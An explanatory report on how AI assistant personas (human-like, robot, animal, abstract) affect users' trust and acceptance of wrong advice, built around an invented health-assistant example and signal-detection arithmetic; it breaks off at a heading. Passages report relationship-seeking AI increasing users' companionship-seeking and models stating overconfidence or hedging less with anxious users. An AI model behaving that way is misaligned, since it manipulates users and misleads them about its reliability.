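Questionnaires can create some of the beliefs they are supposed to measure. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of people placed the chatbot on the "conscious" side of a rating scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not. They more often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Conversation flow and response speed are little indication of whether an answer is right.

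Surveys also tend to show a closer link between human-likeness and trust than experiments do. For *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 people in the United States who had used both ChatGPT and Google. The table compares ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, from the 113 who used both every day and the 60 who used Google daily but ChatGPT less often.

| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
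| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I'd prefer it because it is human-like, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| I'd prefer it because it is easier to use, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.54 | 2.38 |

In one survey, people who used ChatGPT daily trusted it more and found it more human-like. But the survey can't show that one caused the other. People who get good results may use it more, trust it more and come to think of it as having a personality. Daily use was also linked just as strongly to being willing to put up with errors for ease of use, so the link wasn't specific to human-likeness.

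The survey's wording may also partly explain respondents' willingness to accept errors. Each statement combined a preference with its supposed drawback, so someone who preferred ChatGPT might have agreed without thinking about accuracy. Respondents never had to choose between a pleasant answer that was wrong and a duller one that was correct.

### Do liking, trust and reliance move together?

Not reliably. The three experiments that recorded behaviour show different combinations.

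| Experiment | Liking or engagement | Stated trust | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car with a name and voice | No reliable change | No reliable change | Calmer in a crash |
| Human-like chatbot, everyday topics | More engagement | No overall change | Same points entrusted |
| Warm chatbot, factual questions | Not measured | Only trust in chatbots generally | More wrong answers accepted, no reliable change in checking |

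The experiments disagree partly because they measured different behaviours: staying calm, entrusting points and agreeing with an answer. A cue could affect one of these without affecting the others. Agreement with right and wrong answers is the closest of the three to reliance, and only the warmth experiment recorded it.

The risk of the task may matter too, but there is little evidence for this. Abramson and colleagues describe a study in which trust collapsed abruptly after an error by a high-stakes system, while people forgave the same error when little was at stake. That result is about errors, not persona cues. None of the three experiments in the table exposed anyone to a real loss larger than a small payment, so a patient deciding whether to take a second dose may give less weight to a friendly manner than these participants did, or may give it more if frightened.

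Short experiments can miss effects that build up over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested AI that sought a relationship with its users to varying degrees. Relationship-seeking AI raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 percentage points, and the effect was largest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. People who were more distressed at being separated from the AI also had a stronger intention to seek companionship, although this is only a correlation. The paper raises the concern that repeated use could create demand for more use.

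Greater engagement can increase over-reliance even if trust, as measured by a questionnaire, stays the same. If a friendlier manner led someone to ask the health assistant 125 questions instead of 100, and they accepted answers at the same rates as users who saw the robot icon, they would accept 10 wrong answers instead of 8, and about 15 more right ones.

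## Do robot, animal and abstract personas reduce reliance on wrong advice?

In most experiments, people have accepted about as much bad advice from a machine-like adviser as from a human-like one. Researchers have barely tested animals and abstract shapes. The case for using non-human personas to make people more careful depends on four premises:

1. Human-like cues make people expect more of an assistant.
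2. People who expect more of an assistant accept more of its wrong answers.
3. A non-human persona removes the human-like cues.
4. The new persona doesn't create false expectations of its own.

The argument fails if any of the four is false. For example, Dr Hale's face might make users expect good eyesight, but replacing her won't help if they would accept the pill count from any assistant.

Even if every premise is partly true, the overall effect could be small. Suppose a robot icon lowered expected ability by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of expected ability raised the share of wrong answers people accept by 10 percentage points. The robot icon would then lower that share by 3 points. The health assistant gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, so its users would accept about 0.6 fewer of them.

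### Do human-like cues raise expected ability?

Robot, animal and abstract personas sometimes reduce reliance on wrong advice, depending on the cue and the ability being judged. In the robot-picture study by Dennler and colleagues, people expected human-like robots to see and interpret better than machine-like ones, but judged the two about equally competent. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Gong in which students worked through social dilemmas with a computer character. The students rated the character as more competent and trustworthy as its appearance went from a humanoid robot to a real human face.

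Human-like wording in a description may matter less. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people's views before and after they read about language models or recommendation systems. Anthropomorphic language in the descriptions made no meaningful difference, but most of the results for language models were inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible.

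The user's knowledge may also matter. In an online experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people used a financial adviser with different human-like designs. Overall, participants who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more and thought its recommendations less risky to follow. Among people who knew little about finance, seeing it as more human-like was associated with more trust in its ability and, through that trust, lower perceived risk. Among people who knew more about finance, it was associated with higher perceived risk.

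If health advice works the same way, a human-like persona would reassure the users who are least able to spot a mistake. But these links may not be causal, because the researchers could assign the design but couldn't control how human-like each person found it. The study also measured how risky the advice seemed, not whether people followed bad advice.

### Do people accept more wrong advice from a human-like adviser?

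*Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the best evidence that these personas might reduce reliance on wrong advice. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers was more resistant to breakdown, especially when uncertainty was greater. De Visser and colleagues call this "trust resilience". It is useful if an adviser has a brief lapse, but harmful if the adviser has become worse and people should stop listening.

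In the same experiments, human-like attempts to repair trust largely erased the differences between the advisers. A plain computer might therefore keep people's trust just as well if it responds to its mistakes as a person would.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), a later replication, found little evidence of trust resilience. Its 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but none of them clearly kept it for longer. The study was small and used a different task, so it weakens the original finding but does not overturn it.

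People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, had people work towards a shared goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human adviser. People reported more trust in the more human-like advisers, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it. A designer who tested a robot persona only with a questionnaire could wrongly conclude that it reduced reliance.

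*Mobile Health Interventions* describes an even sharper split in an experiment by Lee and Nass. Students saw the opinions of one to four fictional participants, represented by text boxes, stick figures or animated characters. The students rated the animated characters the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the opinions shown in text boxes. The students may have imagined ordinary people behind the text, so the result doesn't show that a plain persona makes an AI more persuasive.

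Appearance also made no difference in two experiments on false information. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, participants watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement that a robot had supposedly prepared. The robot looked human, mechanical or like a mixture of the two. The statement misled participants to a similar extent in each case, even when the researchers drew participants' attention to their trust in the robot.

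Some evidence points the other way. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) cites an earlier study of a medical phone app much like Dr Hale. Young participants, but not older ones, trusted the app more and relied on it more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005, in which adding a human-like face explained only about 2% of the variation in stated trust and in behaviour.

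### A random adviser on a simulated drone mission

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested the second premise with an AI adviser that gave random advice. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which kind it was. The adviser agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

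The first experiment, with 135 people, compared a life-sized humanoid robot with a projection of one. Participants reversed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and its physical presence made no difference. The second experiment, conducted online with 423 people, used three on-screen advisers.

| Adviser | Participants | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 5) | Answers reversed after disagreement |
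| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid that talked and gestured | 146 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 67.9% |
| Machine that talked | 139 | 2.54 | 4.17 | 68.9% |
| Machine that gave its advice as text | 138 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 65.1% |

The talking advisers were slightly more persuasive than the text adviser, a statistically significant difference. Adding a humanoid body to the talking adviser did not make it any more persuasive. The effect seems to have come from the adviser speaking and responding to people's choices.

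All three advisers made participants much less accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time before they heard the advice, but only 41% of the time after the adviser disagreed with them. If they had always switched to the adviser's answer, they would have been right about 35% of the time.

The difference between the humanoid and the silent machine was 2.8 percentage points. If replacing Dr Hale with a silent robot lowered acceptance of every answer by that much, users would accept 0.6 fewer wrong answers and 2.2 fewer right ones per 100 questions. This is only an illustration, because people deciding whether to abandon their own judgement differ from people who have asked a question they can't answer. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest that a human-like body could matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, than in classifying pictures.

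### HATEM and the ship-spotting experiment

Carter and colleagues propose the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM) to explain when human-like cues help. It defines trust as a person's confidence that they can predict when a machine will fail. Experience corrects that prediction over time, so an impressive face should have little lasting effect. Under this model, a human-like feature improves calibration only if it gives people information about likely errors.

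To test this, they had 98 students identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, and analysed the results of 93. For each of 96 pictures, an adviser called SAM named the type of ship and its direction. SAM was right half the time overall: always in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog. Students could accept the advice or enter their own answer, and then found out whether they had been right.

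SAM appeared as a humanoid robot to some students and as a camera eye to others. The pitch of its voice stayed flat, varied at random, or rose when SAM was wrong and fell when it was right. The researchers taught students who heard the last version what the changes in pitch meant.

They measured calibration with d′ ("d-prime"), which is calculated as

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

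where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A score of zero means that someone accepts right and wrong advice equally often. In the first section's invented example, Dr Hale's users would score 1.03 and the robot icon's users 0.97.

| Version of SAM | Average trust rating | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera eye | 4.93 | 2.87 |
| Humanoid robot | 4.93 | 3.06 |
| Monotone voice | 4.55 | 2.06 |
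| Random changes in pitch | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Changes in pitch that showed errors | 5.39 | 4.54 |

SAM's appearance made no reliable difference to trust or calibration, but the informative voice made a very large difference. A d′ of 2.06 could mean accepting 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice, while a d′ of 4.54 could mean accepting 99% and 1%. The random voice seemed about as human-like as the informative one but did not help students spot errors, so the improvement probably came from the information.

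This is good evidence that changing a picture may achieve little, but it is a weaker test of whether human-likeness itself matters. Students who saw the camera eye rated SAM about as human-like as those who saw the robot did, although in a follow-up survey, 17 people who saw both pictures found the robot more human-like. Every version also had a man's name and a recorded human voice.

The setting also limited how much appearance could matter. The researchers told students in advance that SAM struggled in haze and fog, and gave them feedback after every ship. A health assistant's users may never learn which answers were wrong, so a first impression could last much longer. The informative voice also had an unrealistic advantage, because it could draw on the simulator's exact information about when SAM was wrong.

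### Perceived intelligence may matter more than human-likeness

In Holbrook's experiments, people who thought the adviser was more intelligent were more likely to give in to it. Participants rated the three on-screen advisers as similarly intelligent, which may explain why the advisers had similar effects. If so, a non-human persona would reduce reliance only by making the assistant seem less intelligent.

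Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found a similar pattern in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. In 2024, 410 Americans compared the populations of pairs of countries and could change their answers after seeing what they believed was advice from ChatGPT. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time. When it disagreed with their answer, people switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed.

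People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took much more of its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings, such as fear or happiness, took slightly less. These are only correlations, and people may think a system intelligent because they have already found its advice useful. But if crediting a system with feelings does make people take less of its advice, a persona that makes an assistant seem unfeeling won't reduce reliance and might increase it.

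People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious also tended to say they trusted its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not tend to take more of its advice (−0.10). Kulms and Kopp found the same difference between what people said and what they did.

### Does a non-human persona remove the human-like cues?

Changing an assistant's icon removes only some of the cues that make it seem human, because fluent conversation can also have that effect. In Holbrook's second experiment, the machine that gave its advice as text scored only 0.31 points lower for human-likeness than the gesturing humanoid.

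In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Others saw no video. In the first study, with 470 people, the companion video made people credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The machine and tool videos did not reduce these beliefs compared with no video.

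This suggests that strengthening the impression of a mind is easier than weakening it. But the videos were about language models in general, and a persona that users see in every conversation could have a different effect.

The second study, with 604 people, also measured reliance. Participants read responses from a fictitious model called Theta, then answered two-choice factual questions. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. On average, people agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and this barely differed between the videos.

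The machine video affected how people treated contradictions. People who watched it agreed with 57% of Theta's inconsistent answers, compared with 62% across all participants, and with 87% of its consistent answers, compared with 85% overall.

Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting language models as machines could help people stay vigilant. That may be true where contradictions are a sign of error. In this experiment, however, inconsistent answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so rejecting more of them could not in itself make anyone more accurate. It also would not help people catch a wrong pill count in a coherent sentence.

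### What does a machine persona lead people to expect?

Even if a robot persona removes every human-like cue, the fourth premise has a problem, because people also have beliefs about machines. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, secure and unbiased than people the "machine heuristic". A robot icon could bring this rule to mind and raise trust.

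In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, 160 people who made airline reservations were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, the difference was much larger among people who already believed machines were superior, and absent among those who did not. A machine icon could therefore reassure one user and have no effect on another. However, the experiment did not compare two personas of the same AI, and it measured willingness to share card details rather than reliance on wrong advice.

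Beliefs about machines can also reduce trust. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish the positive heuristic from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure the machine heuristic and found that people described machines as "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also as "rigid" and "superfluous".

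*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, found that participants who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding, even when they agreed with the advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

A robot icon might therefore make users trust the health assistant's dose calculations more and its advice about a difficult conversation with a relative less. This could help if the assistant were good at calculation and bad at sensitive advice, but the icon, like a robotic voice, might also make users trust the pill count.

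### The emergency robot

People can follow a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had participants follow a robot to a room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier.

In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. For some people, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in circles. In the emergency, it had red lights and white pointing arms. When the alarm sounded, it directed people to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

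The research involved 42 volunteers, most of them students. In some cases the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into real danger, or that someone had programmed the robot with a better route.

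The experiment shows that people can trust a machine too much even when it doesn't look like a person. It can't show how much of that trust the persona caused, because it didn't compare the robot with a human-like one or an unlabelled one. The words on the robot's side worked much like a job title, and a robot icon labelled "Health assistant" also has a job title.

### Are animals and abstract shapes any better?

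Some companies already use animal personas. Workplace Insight's *People are more likely to accept advice from an AI animal* mentions the transcription service Otter.ai and GoCharlie.ai, which uses a dog. It also reports on seven studies by Anshu Suri and colleagues. The characters in those studies included a bear that helped with advertising copy and a tiger that gave fitness advice.

The first three studies suggest that people are less likely to choose an AI over a human provider when the AI appears as an animal rather than a humanoid robot. An animal persona may therefore reduce use of an assistant without necessarily helping its users recognise mistakes. People who avoid the health assistant also miss its correct answers.

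People were also more willing to accept advice from an AI animal when the advice suited the species. This is a direct problem for the fourth premise. A tiger's strength may make an exercise plan seem more convincing without making it safer. An owl could suggest wisdom and sharp eyesight, so it would be a poor choice for an assistant that miscounts pills.

*Wild Narratives* (2024) assigned 240 people to eight versions of a chatbot that spoke from an animal's perspective. The versions differed in whether the chatbot's identity, words and non-verbal cues were animal-like. The study examined empathy and attitudes towards animals, so it doesn't show whether people would accept wrong advice from such a character.

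In an experiment described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, three groups talked to a chatbot that appeared as a small stylised photograph of a woman, a picture of a robot or, as an abstract persona, a filled circle. The human-like picture led people to disclose more about themselves, but in the airline experiment people gave card details more readily to the machine. Perhaps people prefer a sympathetic listener for personal matters and an impersonal system for payments, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

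No published experiment appears to have given users of a current language model the same answers from human, robot, animal and abstract personas and counted how many right and wrong answers they accepted. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) note that most studies of trust in AI use systems with no particular appearance. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of language models in mental health care, found that most studies did not mention an avatar. One exception used a ghost as a companion for people with anxiety.

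The indirect evidence is mixed. In the study by Dennler and colleagues, people rated animal-like robots low in competence, which suggests that they might be more careful with an animal persona at first. But low expectations can make a good first experience more impressive, as with the toddler travel bot. Even an abstract shape can raise expectations if it reacts to users as Microsoft's Mico did.

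### Should designers make assistants less human-like anyway?

There are reasons to use robot, animal or abstract personas whether or not they reduce reliance on wrong advice. *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, an essay that Philosophy News republished from a philosophy blog, proposes that AI systems have only the human-like qualities "absolutely necessary" for their core functions. Developers who want to add more would have to explain the benefits and show that the risks are acceptable.

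The essay's author is mainly worried about deception and manipulation. People who believe a chatbot cares about them may become attached to it and trust it when they shouldn't. The author wants chatbots to say when appropriate that they aren't human, and to object when users treat them as conscious. These measures could be worthwhile even if users accept as many wrong pill counts from a robot as from Dr Hale.

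One objection is that people enjoy fictional characters without harm and will get used to artificial ones. The author replies that a film has clear boundaries and a fixed script, while a chatbot adapts to each user and can continue the conversation indefinitely. A chatbot with a cartoon fox persona would differ from a film in the same ways. Its obviously fictional appearance may keep users from mistaking it for a person, but they could still become attached to it.

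AIhub's *The AI pretenders* (2022) similarly argues that "friction" from a less natural interface might remind users that they are dealing with a machine and make them more careful with private information. In a survey of 1,000 Australians, 65.5% of those who used a digital assistant didn't know whether they could change its privacy settings. A less natural voice wouldn't tell them whether they could, so the article's other suggestion, that assistants remind people about privacy and security in conversation, seems more useful.

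Critics can argue that the precautionary approach makes assistants less pleasant and harder to use. The essay's author partly accepts this and says it would be self-defeating to make ChatGPT "robotically off-putting". The chatbot experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also suggests that the approach could reduce engagement, since human-like cues increased engagement but did not increase trust overall.

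A less human-like persona could also lead people to reject good advice. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann write in *Let the Machine Decide* that consumers often expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that seem subjective, even though this belief is becoming less accurate. A robot icon might strengthen that belief.

The cost of general caution rises as assistants improve. Suppose a persona lowers acceptance of every answer by the same number of percentage points, and let A be the number of right answers per 100. For each wrong answer that users avoid, they lose

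A / (100 − A)

right ones. That is one right answer for an adviser like SAM, which was right half the time, but four for the health assistant and 19 for an assistant that is right 95% of the time. The trade could still be worthwhile where a mistake could kill someone.

The precautionary rule allows some human-like cues. Carter and colleagues describe a study in which a cartoon character shrugged when a semi-automated car was uncertain. People responded faster and calibrated their trust better with the character than without it. By the essay's standard, the shrug would be easier to justify than Dr Hale's white coat, because it helps people decide when to take over.

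## How can a designer choose persona cues and test them?

Before releasing an assistant, a designer can find out what its persona leads people to expect and whether they accept its wrong answers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Measure how often the assistant is right on each kind of task.
2. List what each persona cue suggests about those tasks.
3. Ask people who have never used the assistant how well they expect it to do each task.
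4. Remove or change the cues that mislead them.
5. Show users a mixture of right and wrong answers and count which ones they accept.
6. Repeat the test after every model update and after several weeks of use.

Researchers have used most of these steps separately, but apparently not all six together.

### Finding the misleading cues

The measurements in step 1 should use questions as real people write them, because a designer who tests only carefully worded questions will overestimate the assistant's accuracy. Someone might ask the health assistant "Can I take this with ibuprofen?" without naming the medicine. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about. The models asked for the missing information or declined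 to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

For step 2, Xiao and colleagues offer a framework with three kinds of alignment. Capability-expectation alignment means that a cue leads users to expect what the system can do, no more and no less. Context-purpose alignment means that the strength of the cue suits the task and its stakes. Cultural-norm alignment means that the cue fits a culture's expectations of conversation. For example, they cite research in which "maybe" sounded polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans. Dr Hale's white coat might suit a clinic's website but still lead users to overestimate what the system can do with photographs. The framework is theoretical, so designers can use it to decide what to check, but not to predict what users will infer.

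The designer gets that information in step 3 if they ask about each task separately. The figures below are invented, but the accuracy column matches the health assistant's 80 right answers in 100.

| Task (25 questions each) | Actual accuracy | Accuracy new users expect of Dr Hale | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about photographs | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| Adding up doses | 96% | 75% | −21 |
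| Checking whether medicines clash | 92% | 80% | −12 |
| General health facts | 92% | 85% | −7 |

Users' estimates of Dr Hale's accuracy average 80%, which is the system's true accuracy. A designer who asked only "How accurate do you think Dr Hale is?" would conclude that the persona set users' expectations perfectly.

The table also helps with step 4. Removing the white coat might lower expectations for photographs, but it could also lower them for medicine clashes, where they are already too low. A notice that the assistant often miscounts pills targets the one task where people expect too much. The designer should ask a new group of people after each change, because the previous group has already seen the old persona.

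### Testing reliance with signal detection

In step 5, users judge answers that the designer already knows to be right or wrong. Let H be the share of right answers they accept and F the share of wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, turns these into two scores:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The z function and d′ are the same as in Carter and colleagues' ship-spotting experiment, where d′ measured how well people told right advice from wrong. The second score, c, measures how readily users accept answers in general. It is negative when they lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

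The table applies both scores to the 100-question example. Its last row is for users who reject every answer about a photograph and accept all the others.

| Users | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona A (Dr Hale) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Persona B (robot icon) | 0.7625 | 0.40 | 0.97 | −0.23 |
| People who know about the photographs | 0.875 | 0.25 | 1.82 | −0.24 |

The difference in c measures how much more reluctant the robot icon makes users to accept answers. People who know about the photographs are as ready to accept answers as users who see the robot icon, but their d′ is nearly twice as high.

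The best value of c depends on how often the assistant is right and how much harm its errors do. If p is the share of right answers, and accepting a wrong answer is R times as harmful as rejecting a right one, then under the theory's standard assumptions

best c = ln[R(1 − p)/p] / d′.

When an assistant is right 80% of the time, Dr Hale's users are about as cautious as they should be if accepting a wrong answer is 1.8 times as harmful as making an unnecessary check (R = 1.8). The robot icon's users are about as cautious as they should be if it is 3.2 times as harmful. If accepting a wrong drug dose is 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary second check, c, which measures users' caution, should be about 0.9, and users of both personas are not cautious enough. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, c should be about −1.4, and users of both personas are too cautious.

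Real users can trust an AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When an AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also reluctant to take it. A persona that made them more cautious would probably have made their decisions worse, which is a good reason to measure c before trying to change it.

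If a user accepts every wrong answer, F is 1 and z(F) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. A user who accepts all 20 wrong answers then has an F of 20.5/21, or 0.976.

The number of users matters too. With 100 people per persona, each judging 100 answers, chance alone could easily produce a difference in d′ of 0.09, so the designer couldn't conclude that Dr Hale's users discriminate better than the robot icon's. The difference in c, however, would be obvious.

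The share of wrong answers in the test should be close to the share in real use, since people who meet many errors may become warier. Signal detection theory assumes that changing this share shifts c but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the assumption on language models judging whether texts were written by AI. When the researchers raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the models' equivalent of c moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. The assumption held approximately for those models, which is only indirect evidence that it holds for people.

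The setting can also matter more than the persona. *AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes a trial at a pharmaceutical manufacturer in which a voice assistant guided experienced operators through maintenance tasks. It spoke either as a friendly expert colleague or as the machine under repair. The personas made no statistically significant difference to trust, workload or usability. When the assistant asked for a password that the researchers had called secure, nearly everyone said it aloud. Vasiliu and Guarese suspect that people trusted the assistant because their employer had endorsed it. If a hospital plans to offer the health assistant under the hospital's name, the assistant should carry that name in the test too.

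### Why a fixed persona can't mark a wrong answer

Because Dr Hale looks the same whether she is right or wrong, her face directly affects c, not d′. A fixed persona can still improve d′ indirectly. It might encourage people to check answers, which could reveal errors, or give them a correct belief about one kind of task. For instance, a persona presented as a calculator could lead people to trust its sums and doubt its reading of photographs. That would work only as long as the assistant had the same weaknesses as a calculator.

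A cue that changes with the task is more flexible. The health assistant could label its dose sums "Calculation" and its pill counts "Rough estimate from photo". The designer only needs to know which tasks the assistant does badly, which step 1 established. But these labels don't show which photo answers are right. To show that, the designer needs a cue that changes with the assistant's confidence in each answer, and that confidence has to be a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right.

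### Stated uncertainty

The simplest such cue is wording. An assistant can say "I think there are fourteen" when it is unsure and "There are fourteen" when it isn't. Models' spontaneous wording is currently a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Sadi and colleagues had two people mark whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

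They also calculated how well wording separated right answers from wrong ones, and got 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, ran with little or no reasoning, and were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Results varied somewhat even among these five models. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%.

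The next table compares a change of persona with several signals attached to individual answers. Users are assumed to reject any answer with a hedge and accept the rest at the same rates as Dr Hale's users. The "good error check", from the animation example, marks 14 of 20 wrong answers and 6 of 80 right ones.

| Change to the assistant | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | d′ | c |
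| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Dr Hale) | 72 | 12 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Robot icon | 61 | 8 | 0.97 | −0.23 |
| Hedges at the rates Sadi and colleagues found | 64 | 9 | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| Hedges based on a good error check | 67 | 4 | 1.88 | −0.02 |
| Declines all photo questions | 63 | 3 | 1.83 | 0.12 |

The hedging these models produce has almost the same effect as the robot icon, in that it makes people reject more answers, right or wrong. The same hedges are much more useful when they are placed using a good check of which answers need them.

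Models may also say the least about uncertainty when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. It also cites research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

Users respond to an assistant's wording. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) summarises several experiments from 2024. In two, how assertive an assistant sounded affected how uncertain or error-prone people thought it was. In another, the assistant's communication style changed users' trust, but a general disclaimer about its limits did not. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) indicates that this overreliance isn't confined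 to English. It is therefore probably better to express uncertainty in the answer itself than in a notice at the bottom of the screen. But if people respond to hedges, badly placed ones will mislead them.

### Source links and refusals

Source links let users find errors the assistant missed, if they open them. Degachi and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, tested whether a persona could encourage users to open such links. They had 57 people read a prewritten conversation about coffee and heart health. A friendly version used humour and emojis, while a scientific version used statistics and cited experts. One of the three replies contained a factual error, and every reply had two links to pages with correct information.

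Two thirds of the participants (38 of 57) never clicked a link. The friendly group opened source pages more often, but persona alone had no reliable effect on how many different links people clicked, how often they agreed with the assistant, or their accuracy, trust in the assistant or satisfaction.

Even the result for source pages is uncertain. Four people opened pages more than 20 times each, and the statistical model estimated 18 coefficients from 57 people, so a few individuals could have produced the result. Each participant also saw only one wrong answer, so the study could have detected only a large difference in F.

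The study inferred participants' reliance from true-or-false questions they answered afterwards. This was an imperfect measure, because some participants misunderstood a correct reply and answered wrongly, and at least one reached the right answer by reasoning from a wrong reply. The test of the health assistant in step 5 should therefore ask users directly whether they would act on each reply.

Degachi and colleagues suggest changing the persona to reflect the assistant's confidence. For people with low health literacy, who clicked more links in the scientific version, the assistant would be warm when confident and colder and more scientific when unsure. Tying the persona to confidence is a good idea, but this version could backfire because the assistant would look most like an expert when it was least likely to be right. When another group chose roles to describe the two personas, "health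 expert" made up 28 of 42 choices for the scientific one and 11 of 44 for the friendly one.

Links can also reassure people who don't open them. One participant was satisfied partly because the assistant supplied links, but admitted to not checking them. Another said, "The reason I use an AI chatbot is to get information in one place". Degachi and colleagues recommend showing a snippet of the source when the user hovers over the link. A snippet seems more likely to help than a friendlier persona because it puts the evidence where people are already looking.

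Declining to answer requires the least from users, because they don't have to notice anything. In the table above, when the assistant declines all photo questions, people accept only 3 wrong answers, but they also miss 10 correct photo answers. They would miss fewer if the assistant asked for a clearer photograph or for the name of the missing medicine.

For some tasks, the assistant could ask for the user's own answer first. Berger and colleagues calculated that if a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person settled disagreements, accuracy would be about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people saw the AI's advice before deciding. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A patient alone at home could use a simpler version by counting the pills before seeing the assistant's count, and recounting if the two differ. This won't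 work for checking whether medicines clash, because most patients have no answer to compare with the assistant's.

### Repeating the test

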